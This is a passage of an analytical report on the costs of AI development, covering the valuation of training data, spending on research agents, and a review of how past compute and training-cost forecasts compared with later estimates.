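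The wage is the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries, and 30 words a minute is a slow typing speed, with no time added for thought. The formula gives about $2.14 per thousand words, or $150 for a novel. At this rate, the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training for most of the models. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

The method's assumptions about writing are deliberately low. It values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although the fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce. However, the V3 ratio seems to count each token as a word, and at the usual three-quarters of a word per token it would be nearer 4,300. The comparison also uses only training costs, which are a small part of research spending. But GPT-4's data would still come to about $12 billion, more than twice OpenAI's entire R&D compute bill for 2024.

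A more serious problem is that many models can learn from the same text, so charging its full replacement cost to each model counts the writers' work repeatedly. Developers would also use data differently if they had to pay for it. Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that a model can train on the same text four times with little loss of quality, so a developer could use the same number of FLOP with a quarter of the text.

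Whether developers owe this money is a separate dispute. Kandpal and Raffel discuss the objection that a programmer who learns from a blog post owes its author nothing. They also discuss the American doctrine of fair use, which may permit training on copyrighted text. Opponents of mandatory payment fear that it would leave only the richest companies able to compete. The paper's figures partly support this fear, since the data would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies it examines, and more than the entire annual revenue at three.

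The replacement cost is far higher than what developers gave up, because they paid almost none of it. Actual payments are harder to find. Reddit disclosed before its 2024 listing that its data-licensing contracts were worth $203 million in total. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That is 20 times Kandpal and Raffel's price for a novel, but the settlement isn't a market price for training rights.

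No large developer seems to publish its total spending on data, and the total is hard to reconstruct because accounts split it across categories. The cost of examples appears under staff if employees write them, may appear under other expenses if a contractor supplies them, and appears under compute if an AI model generates them.

### Research agents: staff or compute?

AI agents that write code and run experiments create the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day by mid-August 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, fitted trends that allow the growth rate to change over time and found that usage had recently been doubling about once a month.

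Later figures are broadly consistent with this. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts the median researcher's usage at $1,500 a day in September and $2,400 in October, a pace that would double it in about six weeks. Usage at the 90th percentile rose faster, from $11,000 to $23,000. Neither rate can last long, since if the median doubled every month for a year, it would reach nearly $10 million a day.

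The growth has also been uneven. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing a plateau of around $150 a day in early summer, then a steep climb from late July. He guesses that the climb happened because staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day is $600,000 a year. That is nearly twice the median pay that Cottier and colleagues assumed, and about half of Anthropic's current cost per employee. OpenAI's cost is probably much lower than its list prices. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic 15% of the price it charged them. If OpenAI's computing costs were the same share of its list prices, the median researcher's agents would cost it about $90,000 a year. The list price is closer to what OpenAI gives up if it could have sold the same capacity to customers.

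The dollar cost of agents also only roughly indicates how much work they do. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer whose 100 agents cost $1.3 million in a month, when an optimised setup would have cost about $300,000.

Physical measures avoid the price problem but have their own weaknesses. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. According to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as a workday, whether or not the agent achieves anything. At Anthropic, the average engineer contributed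 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this does not mean that research moved 45 times faster.

So far, agents seem mostly to supplement researchers. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. The Russian report gives 29% for building training and evaluation environments, so most of that expense probably still goes to human work. Agents may be starting to replace people in support roles, as several OpenAI teams saw fewer researchers come to their office hours for technical help, and one team stopped holding them.

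OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If research effort follows the Cobb-Douglas form, losing 30% of compute and losing 40% of staff reduce effort equally when compute has a weight of about 0.59. That is close to the two-thirds share of spending that Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. The same answers imply that agents raise a team's effort by about 23%. This is only a rough estimate because it relies on hypothetical choices by enthusiastic users, but it is far below the growth in tokens or code.

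Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and spends $2 billion on computing, so staff make up a third of its $3 billion total. If it also buys AI agents from another company for $600 million a year and keeps all its researchers, the staff share falls to 28%. If the agents replace 600 researchers, total spending stays at $3 billion and the staff share falls to 13%. The final training run could use the same number of FLOP in all three cases.

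## How forecasts based on FLOP and on spending have fared

Since 2018, some forecasters have extended a trend in FLOP to predict how large training runs would become, while others have estimated when that trend would become too expensive to continue. Most of the dates they predicted have passed or are close.

### A trend in FLOP and an argument about money

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known models released since 2012. It found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

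OpenAI gave no end date for the trend. It expected cost to limit growth eventually, but the hardware behind the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. In 2018, however, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years.

Brockman's remark appears in a reply by Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, which used dollars to work out when the trend would have to stop:

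years left = log10(spending ceiling / cost of the largest run) × years per tenfold rise in cost

Carey put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero, including experiments, at about $10 million. The price of computation had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so if compute growth stayed on trend, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey set the spending ceiling for a company at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. On these assumptions, companies would have to fall behind the trend between spring 2022 and early 2023, and the government a year or so later. Much cheaper specialised hardware might delay this by three or four years.

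Carey made a small error in this calculation by subtracting a rate in tenfold changes per year from a figure in years per tenfold change. With consistent units, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, and the dates come three to six months earlier.

The trend ended, but no developer came near Carey's spending limits. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and its final run cost $78 million at rental prices, about 1/250 of Carey's limit for a company. Carey had presented the dates as upper bounds, and as upper bounds they were correct. The argument explained why the trend couldn't last but was little help in predicting when it would end.

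### Pricing the trend in 2022

Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar argument in *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They measured training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, and cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices.

A training run that kept to the trend would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than the GDP of the United States. Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, and thought it might already have broken.

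They were right about that. The table extends their trend line with the same 3.4-month doubling time and compares it with training compute estimates for three of the largest models.

| Model | FLOP on the trend line | Estimated FLOP | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 5.5 times |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.7 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^25 | About 80 times |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^26 | About 1,000 times |

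Judged against GPT-4, which came out near the end of his five years, Brockman's forecast was too high by a factor of about 80. A model on the trend line in July 2025 would have cost around $2.5 trillion at Lohn and Musser's price.

Hardware prices made little difference to Lohn and Musser's dates because their projection had FLOP growing more than tenfold a year. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would pass GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. Prices matter more at the actual growth rate of fivefold a year. At that rate, the same improvement in prices delays a 1,000-fold rise in the cost of the largest run by about 14 months, compared with about six months on the 2018 trend. Anyone forecasting today therefore needs a more accurate price forecast than Lohn and Musser did.

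CSET's *AI and Compute* also contains a guess at the training compute and cost of GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Lohn and Musser assumed a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and estimated its compute with OpenAI's scaling equations. They got at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and a cost of about $200 million. Later estimates put GPT-4 at roughly half that compute and 40% of that cost. The guess was much closer than the trend line, but this was partly luck because the assumed size was arbitrary.

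Their broader conclusion has held up less well. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specific applications than on more compute, and they advised governments to prioritize talent over outspending rivals. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* still described demand for the largest models as apparently slowing. Growth in training compute did slow, from more than tenfold a year to about fivefold, but compute still increased 1,600-fold in the roughly five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4. A policymaker told to expect a slowdown would probably not have prepared for an increase that large.

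Later FLOP forecasts did well, so this history doesn't show that dollars make better forecasts than FLOP. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Over the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, that rate predicts a 25-fold to 43-fold increase, and the estimated increase was 25-fold. The cost trend of 2.4 times a year predicts a rise of about 7.6 times over the same period, and the estimated rise was twelvefold by amortised cost and sixfold at rental prices. Both forecasts were within a factor of two, although one pair of models is a weak test. The 2018 trend probably failed because OpenAI fitted it to a few famous results from an unusually fast period, and measuring the same runs in dollars wouldn't have fixed that problem.

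### Building a FLOP forecast out of dollars

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors used both measures together. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and then asked when somebody could afford that much. *Transformative AI and Compute [Summary]*, which discusses the report, divides a forecast of this kind into compute costs, compute spending and algorithmic progress. Multiplied together, they give:

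effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

Spending here means what a developer is willing to pay for the largest training run. Algorithmic progress is the factor by which better methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given result.

Between 2016 and 2023, spending on the largest training runs grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and FLOP per dollar must have grown by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 a year. If better training methods contributed another factor of 1.5 to 3, effective compute grew by a factor of 6 to 15 a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounted for a third to a half of that growth. If spending had stopped rising, effective compute would have kept growing, but much more slowly.

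Dividing a forecast this way reveals errors that cancel each other out. The table compares two hypothetical forecasts, dated to GPT-4's release, with the estimates for Grok 4.

| | Growth in spending | Growth in FLOP per dollar | Growth in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forecast with no price progress | × 25 | × 1 | × 25 |
| Invented forecast with fast price progress | × 5 | × 5 | × 25 |
| Estimate at amortised cost | × 12 | × 2 | × 25 |
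| Estimate at rental prices | × 6 | × 4 | × 25 |

Both invented forecasts get FLOP exactly right, but they imply different outcomes if developers stop increasing their budgets. Training compute would stop growing immediately under the forecast with no price progress, but would keep doubling every year under the one with fast price progress. A forecaster who got the 2025 figure right by accident could therefore be badly wrong about 2030.

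Carey's assumptions contain errors of this kind. They imply that spending would grow six to nine times a year, far above the actual rate, while FLOP per dollar would grow only 1.2 to 1.8 times. If these rates were used to predict FLOP, the low growth in FLOP per dollar would offset only a little of the excess growth in spending. But Carey was predicting cost from FLOP, and in that direction the two errors add up.

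### The first billion-dollar training run

In the best-known forecast in dollars, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and applied a growth rate of 2.4 times a year. The 90% interval for that rate, 2.0 to 2.9, gives a range of about $560 million to $2.3 billion.

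On this trend, the most expensive training run should have cost about $0.7 billion by mid-2026, or 18 times as much as GPT-4. The record in Poleg's chart had risen only about tenfold by July, but the chart lacks the 2026 flagship models of the large American developers.

The Infobae article *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the cost of training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September 2026, at $500 million to $1 billion. It assumes 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Because this is a rental cost, the fairest comparison is with a trend in rental costs, which starts at GPT-4's $78 million and grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

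| Model | Estimated cost | Amortised trend | Rental trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | About $390 million (rental) | $220 million | $470 million |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About $490 million (both methods) | $305 million | $650 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | $500 million to $1 billion (rental) | $830 million | $1.9 billion |

All three estimates are below the rental trend. Astra's is the furthest below and the least reliable. Infobae doesn't give a source for the length of the run or the hourly price, and the price looks more like that of an H100 than a newer chip. The newer B200 rented for over $5 an hour in August, according to Silicon Data, although OpenAI presumably pays less under long contracts.

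Whether the forecast has come true depends on the type of cost. At rental prices, Astra might have reached $1 billion if every assumption was at the top of its range. But Cottier and colleagues forecast amortised cost, which has averaged about half of rental cost, and no published estimate of amortised cost is above $500 million. The projection may still be right, since a model with no published estimate could already have passed $1 billion, though it's possible that nobody will be able to tell.

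OpenAI's next training run could settle the matter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has predicted that it will use 400,000 chips, though he gave no date. At the same duration and prices, the run would cost $2 billion to $4 billion.

Dario Amodei forecast higher spending than the trend implied. In April 2024 he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and, as Cottier and colleagues report it, up to $10 billion within two years. The best candidate for such a run in 2024 is GPT-4.5. Its final run probably cost well under $500 million, but the total comes to about $860 million with a typical allowance for experiments. The hardware would cost $1.6 billion to $4 billion to buy at $40,000 per chip. His forecast for 2024 was therefore too high if he meant only the final run, about right if he included experiments, and too low if he meant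 the purchase price of the hardware.

The ten-billion figure is easier to reject. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 billion buys 5 billion chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, probably more than any other developer. All of them would have needed four months to supply those hours, leaving none for customers or experiments. Anthropic spent only about $11 billion on all its computing from the start of 2025 to March 2026. These figures make a $10 billion final run by April 2026 very unlikely, even without a FLOP count for any particular model.

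### Spending as an early signal

Outsiders usually learn how many FLOP a model's training used only after its release, if at all. Spending can be an earlier indicator, because developers arrange computing capacity long before they use it. Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's compute spending had been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's had been tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its contracts suggest this growth will continue. Contract payments of $70.7 billion are due in the year to September 2027, more than three times its computing expense of roughly $22 billion the year before, although payments and expenses don't always fall in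 the same period.

Because companies book computing capacity before they use it, their current spending also partly reflects old expectations. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic explains that it had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so its supply didn't change when demand surged. Its spending in that quarter therefore reflects its expectations between late 2024 and mid-2025 more than its plans for 2026. In the third quarter, it bought expensive short-term computing to meet current demand, so the jump in that quarter's bill is a poor guide to the long-run trend.

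OpenAI's cloud spending grew somewhat less than its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* cites reports that OpenAI's cloud bill would exceed $15 billion in 2025, about three times the year before. The electrical power of its data centres also tripled, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, but its computing capacity grew more than fourfold because the newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt.

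Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and serving customers, whereas R&D had taken a larger share in 2024. OpenAI's total compute spending tripled between those years, but its R&D compute spending didn't quite double, so a forecaster who used the total to track development effort would have overestimated its growth.

Capital spending by the companies that build data centres is an even earlier signal, and short-range forecasts of it have been accurate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares a February projection of $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 with an actual figure of $156.1 billion. This is a weak test, because the quarter was already under way when Epoch AI made the projection. Capital spending is also only a rough measure of computing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that part of the nearly $700 billion the largest cloud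 companies are expected to spend in 2026 goes to data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

### Spending as a ceiling

Carey based the $20 billion limit for a company on the research budgets of the largest technology firms in 2017. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which isn't for a single run but shows how quickly a limit based on past budgets can go out of date. By March 2024, some forecasters had become less worried about money as a limit. The American think tank CNAS (2024) thought effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's within the expected limits on cost and hardware, with private companies paying for all of it.

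Revenue doesn't set a firm limit on spending either. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since supplied nearly all of that sum, with about $34.5 billion for TPU systems and $15.2 billion for data centres. Epoch AI concludes from this that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

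Most of this lending depends on larger companies. Broadcom has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gives similar support for the data centres. But investors were also willing to rely directly on Anthropic for $4.5 billion of the TPU lending, without Broadcom's backing. They charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest supported part, partly because they are last in line for repayment.

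The Information takes the opposite view in its introduction to a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, calling capital the main bottleneck. It cites a cost of up to $50 billion per gigawatt and projected demand of 156 gigawatts by 2030, which together imply an investment of nearly $7 trillion. These three companies build and rent out computing capacity, so they have to raise the money themselves and may notice the constraint first. Both views could be right, since Anthropic has powerful suppliers to guarantee its debts and a smaller cloud company may not.

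The large technology companies are also reaching the limit of what they can pay for out of their own income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Spending could still grow, but its growth would depend on investors' confidence, which can disappear much faster than cash flow.

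A different kind of ceiling comes from the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. A developer with a small share can grow faster than the industry by taking capacity from other users. If the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, their share after some number of years is:

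share = 20% × (4/3)^years

The developer's share of the supply doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. The supply limits growth sooner if other developers keep pace. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five largest frontier developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of 12 to 16 million in operation. If all five quadrupled their compute every year, they would reach the whole supply between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

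After that, frontier developers could grow only as fast as the industry. For training compute to keep quadrupling, total capital spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI suggests that spending would start at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and, at that rate, exceed $8 trillion in 2030. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

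This is the same kind of argument as Carey's and should be read with the same caution. It gives a latest date for the end of fourfold growth, but growth could slow earlier. The growth rates are also based on two or three years of data. One advantage over the earlier versions is that the ceiling applies to a company's total compute, so a developer can't avoid it by training smaller models, as many did after GPT-4.

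### Which forecasting questions can be resolved

A forecasting question can be resolved only if someone publishes the answer. This has become difficult for questions about FLOP because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, there is little data on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025. Questions about company spending have become easier to resolve now that Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai publish accounts. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, but Tom's Hardware reports that Altman has ruled one out for 2026, so forecasters will depend on leaks for its spending a while longer.

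The questions in the table are invented, but each represents a common type.

| Question | What would resolve it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Will a training run cost $1 billion before 2027? | An outside estimate | Amortised and rental costs can give different answers |
| Will a model pass 10^27 FLOP before 2028? | Epoch AI's database | The largest models may have no estimate |
| Will Anthropic's compute expense exceed $100 billion in 2027? | Anthropic's accounts | The total includes serving customers |
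| Will OpenAI's data centres exceed 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027? | OpenAI's disclosures | OpenAI can stop disclosing |

The question about Anthropic's expense is the easiest to resolve, although a change from cloud contracts to leases could distort the answer. It is also the least related to how much effort went into a particular model. A "no" on the FLOP question could mean that nobody trained such a model or that nobody outside the company could estimate its training compute. A careful question writer would ask whether Epoch AI's database will list one, and accept that this is partly a forecast of Epoch AI's own work.

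We can compare these uncertainties by converting them into time. If FLOP grows fivefold a year, a threefold error in estimating a single run's FLOP shifts the date of a threshold by about eight months. The twofold gap between amortised and rental cost shifts it by more than nine months if cost grows 2.4-fold a year. Much of the uncertainty about a company's total compute comes from definitions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that whether to count the chips cloud companies use to run a developer's models can change an estimate by 10–25%. At fourfold annual growth, even a 25% change shifts the date by about two months. Imperfect data therefore matters less for questions about whole companies than for questions about single runs, provided the question's author states the definition in advance.

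### Predicting capability

All these forecasts concern inputs, so even an accurate one may be of little use for predicting what models can do. In 2018, OpenAI chose to track compute per model because it considered that number the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were. It preferred this measure to the capacity of the largest data centre because developers couldn't always use more chips productively on one model.

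It is difficult to test whether dollars or FLOP better predict capability, because a run's cost equals its FLOP divided by FLOP per dollar, and FLOP per dollar depends largely on the year. Once a statistical analysis includes each model's release date, cost and FLOP contain nearly the same information. The most useful cases would be models trained in the same year at very different prices per FLOP, such as Google's on TPUs and OpenAI's on Nvidia chips, but TPU costs are among the least reliable in the data. Many cost estimates also start from the FLOP count, so they can't be used for an independent comparison.

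A company's research budget could in principle predict how quickly its models improve, including improvements that don't require a larger training run, as with GPT-5. But this approach also calls for caution, because research spending can grow without speeding up progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, warned in an essay against treating OpenAI's 2018 trend as evidence that much more capable systems were coming soon. It gave the example of the pharmaceutical industry, where research spending had grown exponentially while companies developed new drugs at a steady pace.
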